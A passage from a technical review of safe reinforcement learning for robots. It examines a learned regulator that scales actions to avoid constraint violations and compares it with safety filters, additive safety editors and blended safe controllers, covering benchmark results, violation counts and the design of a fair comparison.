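The policy's loss is the negative of the predicted return of the scaled action, −Q_r(s, ã), so the policy learns from the return of the action the robot would actually take. This loss does not include the predicted cost. Dawood and colleagues treat the scaling factors as constants when they update the critics. The policy also receives no gradients from the regulator, which they update separately with its own loss. They keep the pursuit of reward separate from the avoidance of cost because combining the two in one policy can make training unstable.

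Cutting these gradients also avoids the loss of gradient information that occurs when a projection filter is the last layer of the policy. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar call this the zero gradient problem in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals for Action Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An exact clip would cause the same problem if training differentiated through the regulator.

If the factor is a constant in the policy update, the gradient is

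∇θ J = E[∇θ π(s) · (ρ ⊙ ∇Q_r(s, ã))].

The regulator multiplies a proposal of 3 by 0.5 to give 1.5, so half of the reward critic's slope reaches the policy. If the best acceleration is 1, the slope at 1.5 is negative and the policy lowers its proposal. Once the proposal is below 1.5, the regulator passes it unchanged and the policy can continue towards 1. Projection without a penalty could leave the policy's proposal stuck at 3.

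The same shortcut can also push the policy in a useless direction. If the reward critic assigns a higher value to accelerations above 1.5, the policy will raise its proposal from 3 towards 4, but the cart will still accelerate at 1.5. The policy then depends on the regulator, as a policy trained under a filter can come to depend on the filter.

This analysis assumes that the policy update holds the factor constant, which is the most natural reading of the paper. On their laboratory's page for the paper, Dawood and colleagues do not link to any code that would confirm this.

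### Choosing β and λ

Dawood and colleagues tested the two weights on Ant, with three training runs per setting. They tried five values of λ with β fixed at 10, and five values of β with λ fixed at 0.0015.

For an exactly trained regulator, only the ratio λ/β matters, because multiplying both weights by the same number does not change which factor is best. Both sets of tests therefore vary the same quantity. The last column of the table is calculated by applying each setting to the cart with the linear cost used above, and is not from the paper.

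| λ | β | λ/β | Highest executed acceleration of the cart (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 0.0015 | 50 | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| 0.0015 | 30 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 0.0015 | 15 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.0015 | 10 | 0.00015 | 1.5 |
| 0.0015 | 5 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.005 | 4 (no clipping) |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.025 | 4 (no clipping) |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 (no clipping) |

The cart would barely move at the lowest ratio, and at ratios of 0.0003 and above it could break its speed limit.

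On Ant, lower values of λ led to far fewer violations, while higher values led to larger actions and more violations. Dawood and colleagues found the best balance between return and cost at λ = 0.0015.

The results for β fit less well. Dawood and colleagues report that β = 10 minimised violations while keeping the return high. If training were exact, raising β to 50 should have reduced violations further and lowered the return somewhat. Imperfect training may explain the difference, but so may chance, since each setting had only three runs.

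The two sets of tests share one setting, so together they cover nine settings and 27 training runs. On a physical robot, the violations in all of those runs would count toward the method's total. Dawood and colleagues suggest tuning the weights automatically in future work.

The best weights also depend on how the designer measures cost. In two further simulations, of blood glucose control and a chemical reactor, Elnagdi recorded the size of each violation instead of ending the episode. Expressing those violations in a unit ten times smaller would make every cost ten times as large, which would have the same effect as multiplying β by 10.

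### What takes the place of the model

The regulator needs a cost signal that registers violations as they happen, but it does not need equations for the system's dynamics, a backup controller or a precomputed safe set. In the locomotion tasks, the simulator records a cost whenever the robot's centre of mass moves faster than a set limit. A physical robot would have to measure that speed.

The regulator also needs violations to learn from. Until the critics predict some cost, the first term of the loss has nothing to reduce, and training only pushes the factors towards 1. The regulator therefore cannot protect the robot from a kind of failure the critics have not yet learned to predict. As it gets better at preventing violations, the critics also have fewer new ones to learn from. The model-free filter of Sue and colleagues likewise had to learn from failures, whereas a shield can block a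 dangerous action before the agent has ever tried it.

Finally, the method depends on two assumptions about the system, which Dawood and colleagues state explicitly:

- Monotonicity: the predicted cost Q_c(s, ρ⊙a) falls as the factors approach zero.
- Safety of inaction: an action of zero is safer than a large one.

Dawood and colleagues expect both to hold for many robots, because high torques wear out actuators and large contact forces can damage joints. They suggest designing costs to have this structure. The speed limits in their locomotion tasks fit it well, since large actions are most likely to make a robot exceed them. A hovering drone does not fit this structure, because cutting its thrust makes it fall.

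These assumptions are prior knowledge about the dynamics, even though they involve no equations. An engineer has to know what the robot does when its motors receive a zero command, and whether that is safe in every state it might reach.

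## Which actions can scaling not produce, and what does that cost?

A regulator can only execute actions that lie between zero and the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes (3, −2), the first motor can receive anything from just above 0 up to 3, and the second anything from −2 to just below 0. The regulator cannot reverse a motor's proposed direction, make it push harder than proposed, or start it when the proposal is zero.

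Suppose a gust of wind pushes the cart to 1.05 m/s, above its limit of 1.0 m/s, while the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s². A projection filter executes −0.5 m/s² instead, which brings the cart back to 1.0 m/s after one step. The regulator can only scale the proposal to between 0 and 1 m/s², so after one step the cart is moving at between 1.05 and 1.15 m/s. The track has no friction, so the cart stays above the limit until the policy proposes braking. The policy's loss contains no cost term, so the policy will learn to brake only if braking brings more reward.

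Training can partly prepare the regulator for gusts. If gusts have caused violations before, the cost critics will predict some cost at 0.98 m/s, and the regulator may hold the cart at a lower speed. A margin of 0.05 m/s is enough for a single gust of that strength. But several gusts in the same direction add up, and without braking no fixed margin will be enough for them all.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

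A humanoid robot collapses when its motors receive no torque. Inaction is still safe in the locomotion tasks of Dawood and colleagues, but only because a fall does not count as a violation unless the robot also exceeds the speed limit.

On a drone, even partly scaling down an action can be dangerous. *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a Crazyflie 2.1, whose rotors can lift at most 1.88 times the drone's weight, so it needs about 53% of full thrust just to hover. If the drone is falling and the policy proposes full thrust, scaling it by 0.5 leaves too little thrust to stop the fall.

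A designer could define the action as the difference from hovering thrust, so that an action of zero keeps a level drone in the air. A tilted drone would still accelerate sideways until its rotors turned it upright.

Balancing a pole on a cart has the same problem, because a leaning pole falls without a push in the right direction. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this task. Its safe fallback action is Fs, where F is a fixed matrix and s is the state, made up of the cart's position, the pole's angle and how fast both are moving.

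A car 10 metres from a wall and moving at 10 m/s must brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it. With a zero action, it coasts into the wall. If the policy proposes braking at 8 m/s² and the regulator halves that to 4 m/s², the car still hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Standing still can also be unsafe, as it was for the robot in the hallway with the sweeping obstacle.

An accurate regulator would not weaken braking, because braking harder lowers the predicted cost, so both terms of the regulator's loss push the scaling factor towards 1. The regulator then does no harm, but it doesn't help either, because safety depends entirely on the policy proposing to brake. Dawood and colleagues leave constraints that do not depend on the size of the action to future work.

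### Scaling can also turn an action

Suppose the two components of an action are a robot's eastward and northward velocity. The proposed action (1, 1) points 45° north of east. Scaling the components by 1 and 0.2 gives (1, 0.2), which points about 11° north of east. The robot may now hit a pillar to the east that the original action would have avoided. On a car with two independently driven wheels, the same factors turn straight driving into a sharp turn.

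The monotonicity assumption can therefore fail for a single component even if stopping completely would be safe. Accurate cost critics would detect this because they evaluate the scaled action as a whole. The regulator could even use the effect to steer around an obstacle, but it can't change the sign of either component, so a robot heading north-east can never turn west or south.

Using a single factor for the whole action preserves its direction, but slows every motor as much as the riskiest one. Dawood and colleagues suspect that their single-factor regulator failed on Humanoid because risk differs between joints.

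Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, found a similar pattern with known limits on how much each joint's command could change per step. In Humanoid, the limit was 0.8 for six joints, 0.5 for another six and 0.2 for the remaining five. One method used a single radius for all joints, which had to be the smallest limit, 0.2. Even a box that limits every joint to 0.2 contains only a millionth of the permitted combinations of changes.

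With SAC and five random seeds, the single radius gave an average return of 2,742, compared with 5,620 for a method with a separate radius for each joint. The single radius's returns also varied far more between seeds. These results support Dawood and colleagues' explanation, although Liao and colleagues kept the radius the same in every state, while a regulator's shared factor can change from state to state.

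Another possible cause is the regulator's loss. If the penalty for shrinking adds one logarithm per factor, the penalty for halving all 17 of Humanoid's actions is 17 times as large with separate factors as with a shared one. With the same λ, the shared regulator would therefore shrink actions much more readily, and the difference would be greatest on the robot with the most motors. Dawood and colleagues do not mention adjusting λ for this comparison, so excessive shrinking may explain part of the failure.

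### Does scaling preserve exploration?

Even a constant factor narrows exploration. A factor of 0.5 halves the standard deviation of the accelerations a policy draws and puts the largest ones out of reach. With 17 motors and a factor of 0.8 for each, the reachable actions fill only about 2% of the original volume. This exaggerates the practical loss, because a robot does not need to try every combination, but the effect of mild scaling still compounds across motors.

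Cao and colleagues derive the same reduction in variance for their own method and treat it as an advantage. Near a safety limit, smaller random variations make an accidental violation less likely. This is a good reason to scale actions, but the added safety comes from restricting exploration.

Training the regulator restricts exploration further, because the closer it comes to minimising its loss, the more it clips actions and causes aliasing, as a safety filter does.

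Cutting the gradient between the regulator and the policy reduces the effect on learning, because the policy still receives a signal when the regulator clips its proposed actions. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) attributes the loss of gradient under projection to the tight coupling between the policy update and the projection layer. Its method computes a permitted reference action and trains the policy to move towards it.

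A regulator has no such reference action, so its policy may keep raising proposals that the regulator clips. *RECREG* (2026) warns of this problem in a method that overrides actions, where the policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high expected rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an "anticipation loss", which trains the policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones. A similar loss might keep a regulator's policy from raising proposals beyond what the regulator allows.

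Dawood and colleagues avoid a more serious error, which Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) describe in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. In this shortcut, the critic learns only from corrected actions, but the policy update evaluates the uncorrected proposal. Kasaura and colleagues object that the critic has no well-defined value for an action the robot is not allowed to execute. The regulator's policy update evaluates the scaled action, but its gradient is still approximate because it ignores how the scaling factor changes with the proposal.

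None of this provides the missing experience. If three proposed actions lead to the same acceleration, the replay buffer contains three examples of that acceleration and none of the alternatives, no matter how the policy learns from them.

The restriction also changes during training. It is weak at first because the cost critics have no violations to learn from. Later, the critics may overestimate the cost of a large but harmless action, especially because the regulator uses the higher of two predictions. If the regulator then stops the robot from trying that action, the critics get no data to correct the mistake.

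Dawood and colleagues do not report which states the robots visited or which actions they tried, so their evidence about exploration is indirect. The regulator's returns were mostly higher than, or similar to, those of five other safe methods. They did not compare it with plain SAC or TD3, which would show what the regulator itself changes. Two of the five methods build on PPO, which usually needs more data than SAC, and a third, RESPO, could reach comparable returns with nine million training steps. Some of the regulator's lead may therefore come from its underlying algorithm.

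On Ant, however, the TD3 version of the regulator received 41% less reward than SRCPO, a competing method. This could be because the regulator restricted exploration, or because it kept the robot closer to its speed limit or below it. Recording the range of executed actions with and without the regulator would help separate these explanations.

### Adding a correction instead of multiplying

An additive correction can reverse an action. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, train a second policy, the safety editor, to adjust the proposals of the first. If the proposal is â, the edit is Δa and every component must stay between −A and A, the executed action is

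a = min(max(â + 2Δa, −A), A).

Multiplying the edit by 2 lets the editor replace any proposal, including zero, with any other permitted action. For the cart at 1.05 m/s, an edit of −0.75 changes the proposal from 1 to −0.5, the same action that projection produces.

Like the regulator, the editor learns from a critic that predicts future violations, and it needs no model of the system. It also tries to minimise the loss of expected reward,

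max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)),

where Q is the reward critic. An edit that leaves the expected reward unchanged is free, even if it changes the action a great deal. Training adjusts the weight on safety automatically, raising it whenever violations exceed a target rate.

Yu and colleagues tested the editor with nine random seeds on 14 tasks. In 12, a robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box among obstacles, and in the other two, a car had to drive around a racetrack. The target was at most one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each method by its performance relative to unconstrained SAC, and reduced the score in proportion if violations exceeded the target. The editor averaged 1.10. The next best method, SAC with an adjustable penalty on violations and a policy network twice the usual size, averaged 0.67.

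Yu and colleagues also looked at exploration more directly than Dawood and colleagues did. They drew 100 paths at each of four stages of training on one map with obstacles. After 10% of training, the penalised SAC robot stayed in a small region, whereas the robot with the editor soon explored the gaps between obstacles. Yu and colleagues call this guarded exploration, in which the editor redirects an unsafe action and the robot carries on instead of learning from penalties to keep away. The drawings show where the robots went on only one map, and they do not measure coverage.

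In further tests, performance on the obstacle tasks was clearly worse when the editor's output replaced the proposal instead of being added to it. Yu and colleagues explain that most proposals are already safe, so an additive editor can usually output something close to zero, which is easier to learn. Replacing the reward-based penalty with the distance between the two actions made little difference on the obstacle tasks, but on the racetrack with obstacles, the car hardly improved. The size of a steering change doesn't reliably indicate how much reward it loses.

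The safety modulator of Qi and colleagues uses a similar formula,

u = clip(ū + Δu, −u_max, u_max),

where ū is the proposal and Δu the correction. It goes back to penalising distance, with ½‖u − ū‖². Qi and colleagues trained it in simulation to make the Crazyflie hover at a height of 1.5 metres without rolling, pitching or yawing too far. They then ran five tests on the real drone. It broke the angle limits 47.8 times per test on average, compared with 242.2 times for plain SAC.

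This shows that additive modulation can work on a system that cannot simply switch off its motors. It is weaker evidence of how well the modulator itself works, because plain SAC had no safety objective and the only other baseline, SAC with an adjustable penalty, failed to learn the task in simulation. Qi and colleagues also changed the reward critic to reduce overestimation, so part of the improvement may come from that change.

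An editor that can reverse an action can also make worse mistakes. If the critics are wrong, it can turn gentle braking into full acceleration. A regulator's output stays between zero and the proposal, so its mistakes are limited in systems where inaction is safe.

On Dawood and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, the SAC version of the regulator achieved more than four times the safety editor's return on Ant and nearly 20 times on Humanoid, but 10% less on Swimmer. These tasks favour the regulator because smaller actions usually reduce speed. Dawood and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the obstacle and racing tasks that Yu and colleagues designed the editor for, where the safe response is often to steer.

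### Scaling towards a safe action

Scaling can reverse an action if it shrinks proposals towards a point other than zero. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes a method called the ray mask, which scales actions towards the centre c of a known set of permitted actions. It executes

c + (d_permitted / d_full)(a − c),

where the two distances run from c, in the direction of the proposal a, to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full range.

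For the cart at 1.05 m/s, the permitted accelerations run from −4 to −0.5, centred on −2.25. The ray mask changes a proposal of 1 to −1.34 and a proposal of 4 to −0.5. Every executed action is safe, and different proposals always produce different actions, so there is no aliasing. But the mask also changes proposals that were already safe, and someone has to supply the permitted set. Kasaura and colleagues tested two related mappings on simulated robots and found that they performed about as well as existing methods with less computing time.

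Cao and colleagues replace zero with the output of a safe controller. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

ã = (1 − λ)a + λa_safe,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the system approaches its safety limit. If a_safe were always zero, this would be a regulator with a single shared factor of 1 − λ. For the cart, full braking could serve as the safe action. With λ = 0.3, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5.

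The weight λ depends on the state, not on the size of the proposed action, so different proposals still produce different actions until λ reaches 1 at the limit. Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with several alternatives, using five random seeds. One alternative, residual learning, adds the policy's action to the safe controller's. Another switches completely to the safe controller when the system gets too close to the limit.

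| Method | Cart-pole return | Cart-pole violations | Quadrotor return | Quadrotor violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 478.6 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 2,437.2 |
| Residual learning | 477.6 | 16.4 | 0.4 | 1,258.8 |
| Switching to the safe controller | 384.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |

On the quadrotor, plain SAC learned almost nothing in the time available, so much of AutoSafe's lead probably comes from starting with a good controller. But residual learning also had a safe controller and did no better than SAC. Residual learning adds the policy's action to the safe controller's, so the policy can cancel the safe action, whereas AutoSafe reduces the policy's influence as danger increases.

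AutoSafe gives up the regulator's main advantage because it uses a model of the system to compute both the safe controller and the measure of distance to the limit. Cao and colleagues note that an inaccurate or overcautious model can restrict exploration and lower the return.

Another option is to change the policy so that it proposes a safer action. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) selectively edits an existing driving policy, using estimates of which states are safe or recoverable. The edited policy stayed safe in 99.1% of the 1,464 scenarios that the original had handled safely, compared with 59.5% after conventional reinforcement learning updated the whole network. It was also safe in 117 of the 244 scenarios that the original had handled unsafely.

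## Which approach leaves fewer constraint violations?

Dawood and colleagues report that their regulator led to up to 126 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods. That figure compares it with the competitor that broke the limit most often on one simulated robot. The competitor with the fewest violations on the same robot had about three times as many as the regulator. None of the competitors was an external safety filter, so the benchmark does not show whether scaling or filtering leaves fewer violations.

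### The regulator's benchmark

The benchmark has five locomotion tasks from Safety Gymnasium, for the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker2d and Humanoid. Each task sets a speed limit for the robot's centre of mass, and every step above the limit adds 1 to the cost. *V-OCBF* (2025), which presents a safety filter learned from recorded data, lists the limits for four of these robots, ranging from 0.23 m/s for Swimmer to 3.21 m/s for HalfCheetah.

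Dawood and colleagues trained a SAC version and a TD3 version of the regulator and compared them with five other methods, using three random seeds for each:

- PPO-PID adds a penalty for violations to PPO and adjusts the penalty's weight with a feedback controller, which keeps training more stable.
- Simmer also builds on PPO and gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an extra input.
- RESPO estimates which states are safe or allow recovery, and trains the policy to stay in them or return to them.
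- SRCPO limits a measure of risk that gives extra weight to the costliest outcomes.
- The safety editor of Yu and colleagues trains a second policy to correct the first.

The paper's tables give each competitor's cumulative cost divided by the regulator's, not the costs themselves. A ratio of 2 means the competitor had twice as many violations as the regulator, and a ratio below 1 means it had fewer.

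| Task | Highest ratio, TD3 version | Lowest ratio, TD3 version | Lowest ratio, SAC version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 64.1 (Simmer) | 12.8 (RESPO) | 8.4 (RESPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 19.8 (PPO-PID) | 1.15 (RESPO) | 1.65 (RESPO) |
| Swimmer | 86.7 (Simmer) | 2.84 (safety editor) | 1.77 (safety editor) |
| Walker2d | 126.2 (PPO-PID) | 3.15 (safety editor) | 0.48 (safety editor) |
| Humanoid | 5.2 (PPO-PID) | 1.23 (RESPO) | 1.29 (RESPO) |

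The TD3 version had a lower cost than all five competitors in every task, but its leads over RESPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid were small enough to be chance, given only three seeds. The SAC version had about twice as many violations as the safety editor on Walker2d. SRCPO had higher returns than either version on Ant, and so did the safety editor on Swimmer. The SAC version's results contradict Dawood and colleagues' claim that it had higher returns and lower costs than earlier methods in all environments.

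A robot can have a low violation count because it hardly moves, and this seems to explain some of RESPO's results. The SAC version's return was about 4 times RESPO's on HalfCheetah, 14 times on Humanoid, 25 times on Ant and 205 times on Walker2d. The Walker2d ratio is so large mostly because RESPO had learned almost nothing by then.

The best evidence for the regulator comes from HalfCheetah, where its returns were within about 2% of SRCPO's, but SRCPO had 16 times as many violations as the TD3 version and 24 times as many as the SAC version. No competitor beat either version on both return and cost in any task. The regulator works well on these tasks, even if the figure of 126 greatly overstates its lead.

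Two pairs of entries in the tables are inconsistent. Most of the returns on Swimmer imply that the SAC version earned about 13% more than the TD3 version. But in the comparisons with RESPO, the SAC version earned only 1.2 times RESPO's return while the TD3 version earned 4.6 times, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The safety editor's returns on Ant have a similar but smaller mismatch.

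### Scoring return against cost

Dawood and colleagues divide the return by the cumulative cost to get a return-to-cost ratio, so a method can make up for violations by earning more. On Walker2d, the SAC version had about 2.1 times the safety editor's violations but also 2.95 times its return, so its ratio was about 1.4 times as high. The ratio is a reasonable measure if a higher return can justify more violations, but it fits poorly with the cost budget of zero that Dawood and colleagues set as their aim.

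The ratio is also undefined for a method with no violations, so a filter that prevented every violation would have no score, no matter how much its robot achieved.

Dawood and colleagues plot the return divided by the logarithm of the cumulative cost, which makes the curves easier to read but shrinks differences in safety. For the same return, a robot with 100 violations scores only twice as high as one with 10,000. Plotting return and violations on separate axes would keep the curves readable without shrinking these differences.

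### Problems with the comparison

The underlying algorithm has a large effect on the violation count. On Walker2d, the SAC version had 6.6 times as many violations as the TD3 version, although both used the same regulator. This gap is wider than the one between the TD3 version and the safety editor. On HalfCheetah, however, the TD3 version had about 1.4 times as many violations as the SAC version.

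The highest ratios in the table all come from comparisons with PPO-PID and Simmer, which both build on PPO. We cannot separate the effect of the safety method from that of the algorithm by comparing PPO with one safety method to TD3 with another. The safety editor is a better match for the SAC version because it also uses SAC. It had 16 times as many violations as the SAC version on Ant, 1.7 to 1.9 times as many on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid, and about half as many on Walker2d.

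Dawood and colleagues do not state in the text how many steps each method trained for. They note that RESPO could reach comparable returns after nine million steps, though with many more violations and without converging on Humanoid, so the benchmark probably used far fewer steps. If all methods trained for the same short time, the slower ones were still learning when training ended. If some trained for longer, they had more opportunities to break the limit, so the methods' cumulative costs are not directly comparable.

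The tasks also suit the regulator, because smaller actions usually mean lower speeds. The benchmark has no obstacles to steer around and no state in which the robot must act to stay safe, so it doesn't test the weakness discussed in the previous section, that a regulator can't reverse or strengthen an action.

The most important omission from the comparison is an external filter, because the paper presents scaling as an alternative to one. The safety editor comes closest, since it can overwrite an action completely, but its corrections are learned and have no guarantee. *V-OCBF* shows that researchers can test a filter on speed-limit tasks. Its safety function is the speed limit minus the robot's current speed, which shrinks as the robot accelerates and so indicates danger before any violation. The cost signal in the regulator's benchmark stays at 0 until the robot exceeds the limit.

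### The noise test

Dawood and colleagues give absolute violation counts for one further experiment, in which they tested the regulator with random noise added to the observations and actions throughout training, to simulate imperfect sensors and motors. They do not say which task or version of the regulator they used, or how many seeds they ran.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Return after 1,000,000 steps | Cumulative cost after 500,000 steps | Cumulative cost after 1,000,000 steps |
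|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,571 | 199 | 412 |
| 0.025 | 2,016 | 195 | 312 |
| 0.05 | 2,089 | 282 | 533 |
| 0.10 | 1,510 | 387 | 849 |

At the highest noise level, constraint violations roughly doubled and the return fell by 41%. Even then, the robot exceeded the limit on fewer than one step in a thousand, so the regulator still worked under noise. No other method was tested this way, so the result does not show whether the regulator handles noise better than other methods. Violations were lowest with a little noise rather than none, which suggests that chance affects these counts considerably.

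The regulator kept violations rare but did not learn to eliminate them. Without noise, the robot had 199 violations in the first half of training and 213 in the second. At the highest noise level, it had 387 in the first half and 462 in the second. The cumulative cost was still rising at every noise level when training ended, although Dawood and colleagues describe the costs as bounded.

One likely reason is the regulator's loss, which allows some predicted cost in exchange for larger actions. The policy also receives no penalty for violations, so it still learns to move fast whenever speed earns reward. More training might reduce errors in the cost critics, but it wouldn't remove the trade-off in the loss.

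### Smooth and hard intervention with the same fallback

No published study appears to have trained a regulator and an external filter on the same task, and no independent group seems to have repeated the regulator's benchmark. The regulator paper appeared at a conference in June 2026, so other groups have had little time to do either.

Cao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared AutoSafe, which gradually blends in a safe controller, with a hard switch that hands over to the same controller at a threshold. Both methods used the same measure of distance to the limit. Two other methods, a filter based on a control barrier function and a blending method called AdaLam, are useful for interpreting the result.

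The table gives the number of violations during training, averaged over five seeds. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (200,000 training steps), controlling blood glucose with insulin (100,000 steps), flying a quadrotor to a target (1,000,000 steps) and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground (500,000 steps).

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
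| Plain SAC | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Hard switch | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier-function filter | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| AdaLam | 39.8 | 0 | 47,150 | 961 |

AutoSafe and the hard switch differ in violations mainly on the quadrotor, and that difference depends on the intervention threshold. Cao and colleagues tested several thresholds, from intervening only at the edge of the certified safe region to giving the safe controller full control at all times. With the threshold set three quarters of the way toward full control, neither method violated a constraint in any task. An engineer could therefore match AutoSafe's violation count by making the hard switch intervene earlier.

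The returns at that threshold still differed, but neither method had the higher return on every task. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe had a return of 694, compared with 23 for the hard switch. On the four-legged robot, the hard switch had the higher return, 1,970 to AutoSafe's 1,479. Its return was also slightly higher on the glucose task at every threshold.

Smooth intervention may still help a policy learn to stay away from the limit. In a separate cart-pole test, Cao and colleagues moved the target 0.1 or 0.2 metres away from the position to which the safe controller returns the cart, so the task conflicted with the safe controller. With the hard switch, the number of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the policy relied on the safe controller less and less. Extra interventions reduce return, and if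 the safe controller sometimes fails, each one also adds a chance of a violation.

Whether a method intervenes smoothly or hard does not by itself predict how many violations it leaves. AdaLam is smooth, but it adjusts its blending weight only to improve the return, and on the quadrotor it had about 19 times as many violations as plain SAC. AutoSafe ends with a hard intervention, in which the safe controller takes over completely at the edge of the safe region. The regulator, like AdaLam, has no such step, but it learns from cost, so AdaLam's results do not predict how it would perform.

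The barrier-function filter performed badly even though it is a hard method. Cao and colleagues used the distance to each limit as its function h. For the cart-pole's position limit, this is the same mistake as in the earlier car example, because distance alone does not account for braking. They also report that the filter's optimisation problem often had no solution near the limit, and that more tuning might help. These counts come from a poorly designed filter, so they don't show how well a well-designed one would perform.

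### Violation counts across studies

Each of the other available studies tested its own method on its own system. The table covers violations during training unless noted otherwise. A dash means the study reports a share of steps or a result per run instead of a total.

| Method | System | Prior knowledge or preparation | Training steps | Violations | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, Dawood and colleagues | Robot with a speed limit | Zero action is safe | 1,000,000 | 412 without noise, 849 with the most noise | Not stated |
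| Predictive filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Quadrotor, simple simulator | Accurate model, error bound, backup controller | – | 0.22% of steps | 5 |
| The same filter | Quadrotor, detailed simulator | Approximate linear model, error bound, backup controller | – | 2.7% to 11.9% of steps | 5 |
| Rollout-based filter, Oh and colleagues | Car with walls or pillars | Exact simulator, 2,000,000 earlier steps | 100,000 or 150,000 | 0 | 5 |
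| Value-based filter, Oh and colleagues | The same car | 2,000,000 earlier steps in the simulator | 100,000 or 150,000 | Some | 5 |
| Hard switch, Cao and colleagues | Quadrotor | Linear model, safe controller | 1,000,000 | 50.0 | 5 |
| AutoSafe, Cao and colleagues | Quadrotor | Linear model, safe controller | 1,000,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Safety layer, Dalal and colleagues | Ball and spaceship | 1,000 episodes of random actions per task | – | 0 in evaluation episodes | 10 |
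| Filter trained in a learned model, Eisele and colleagues | Cart-pole | Initial data, with failures | – | At most 1 per run | 10 |

These numbers are not enough to rank the methods. The regulator had 412 violations in a million steps, or 0.04%, about a fifth of the predictive filter's 0.22%. The filter's rate comes from a task that pushed a quadrotor against its limits on every lap, and without a filter the quadrotor broke them on 67% to 83% of training steps. The regulator's noise test has no run without the regulator, so we can't tell how many violations the regulator prevented there.

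The studies also count different events. In the car tasks, a collision ends the episode, so each episode can have at most one violation. In the speed-limit tasks, every step above the limit counts, so the total depends on how long a step lasts. According to *V-OCBF*, one step lasts 0.008 seconds for Walker2d and 0.05 seconds for Ant. One second of speeding can therefore add 125 violations for Walker2d but only 20 for Ant.

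Several of the totals leave out earlier violations, such as those by Oh and colleagues' safety agent and those in the safety layer's random data. The regulator learns during the same run, so its count includes its early mistakes. On a physical robot, these omissions could easily matter more than the differences in the table.

A method's results on one system may not carry over to another. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried the safety layer and constrained policy optimisation on their quadrotor, and neither learned the task. They suggest that the task had too many dimensions and that staying safe was too difficult for these methods.

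### A guarantee and a low count

If the real system behaves as the model allows, a safety filter is guaranteed to prevent every violation from any starting state it covers, whatever action the policy outputs. A count of observed violations doesn't depend on that assumption, but it describes only the states the robot visited and the policies it used.

A robot that has no recorded violations may still commit one later. If each episode independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance of completing n episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean episodes, p could therefore still be as high as 1%. Showing that p is below one in a million would take about three million clean episodes, all under the conditions in which the robot will later work.

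Violation counts are harder to interpret during training because the policy keeps changing. A regulator may have kept one policy safe, but after another thousand updates the policy may propose quite different actions, and the regulator's cost critics may have no data about them. A filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after those updates.

The guarantee depends on the model's error bound, so an engineer who is 99% sure of the bound can be at most 99% sure of the guarantee. If the bound fails, the guarantee no longer limits the number of violations. The predictive filter's results fit this concern. With every penalty weight tested, violations were at least 12 times as frequent in the detailed simulator as in the simple one. The filter relied on an approximate linear model in the detailed simulator, but that model's error is probably only part of the reason. The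 simulators and tasks differed in other ways too, and softened constraints allowed some violations in both.

Engineers can check the premise of a guarantee before anything goes wrong by measuring how far the system departs from the model and comparing the largest error with the bound. To check a regulator, they run it and count violations.

### A fair test

A fair experiment would train every method with the same algorithm, such as SAC, and with the same networks, starting states and number of steps. Hamilton and colleagues found that inconsistencies such as unequal starting states had produced most of the claimed advantage in earlier studies. The experiment would compare six versions:

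- SAC without any correction, to show how many violations there are to prevent
- SAC with the regulator
- SAC with the safety editor
- SAC with a learned filter, such as that of Sue and colleagues, which receives the same cost signal as the regulator
- SAC with a predictive filter and an accurate model
- SAC with the same filter and a model that is wrong by a known amount.

The regulator and the learned filter need similar prior knowledge, so comparing their constraint violations would show whether scaling or overriding actions makes better use of recorded costs. For a fair comparison, both would have to receive the same signal, either the 0-or-1 cost or the continuous margin to the limit.

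The tasks used to compare the two approaches should include at least one that suits each. A speed limit favours scaling, whereas an obstacle course requires steering, and a quadrotor or cart-pole needs the right action at the right moment to stay upright. If the scaling regulator did well only on the speed limit, its results would reflect the choice of task. If it also did well on the obstacle course, its inability to reverse an action would matter less in practice than in theory.

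The count would have to include every violation from the start of data collection, even those in runs used only to choose settings, such as the 27 runs that tested the regulator's weights on Ant. Researchers should report the number of violations, how far each one exceeded the limit, and the number of episodes with at least one violation. They should also compare methods at similar returns, since a robot that stands still rarely breaks a speed limit.

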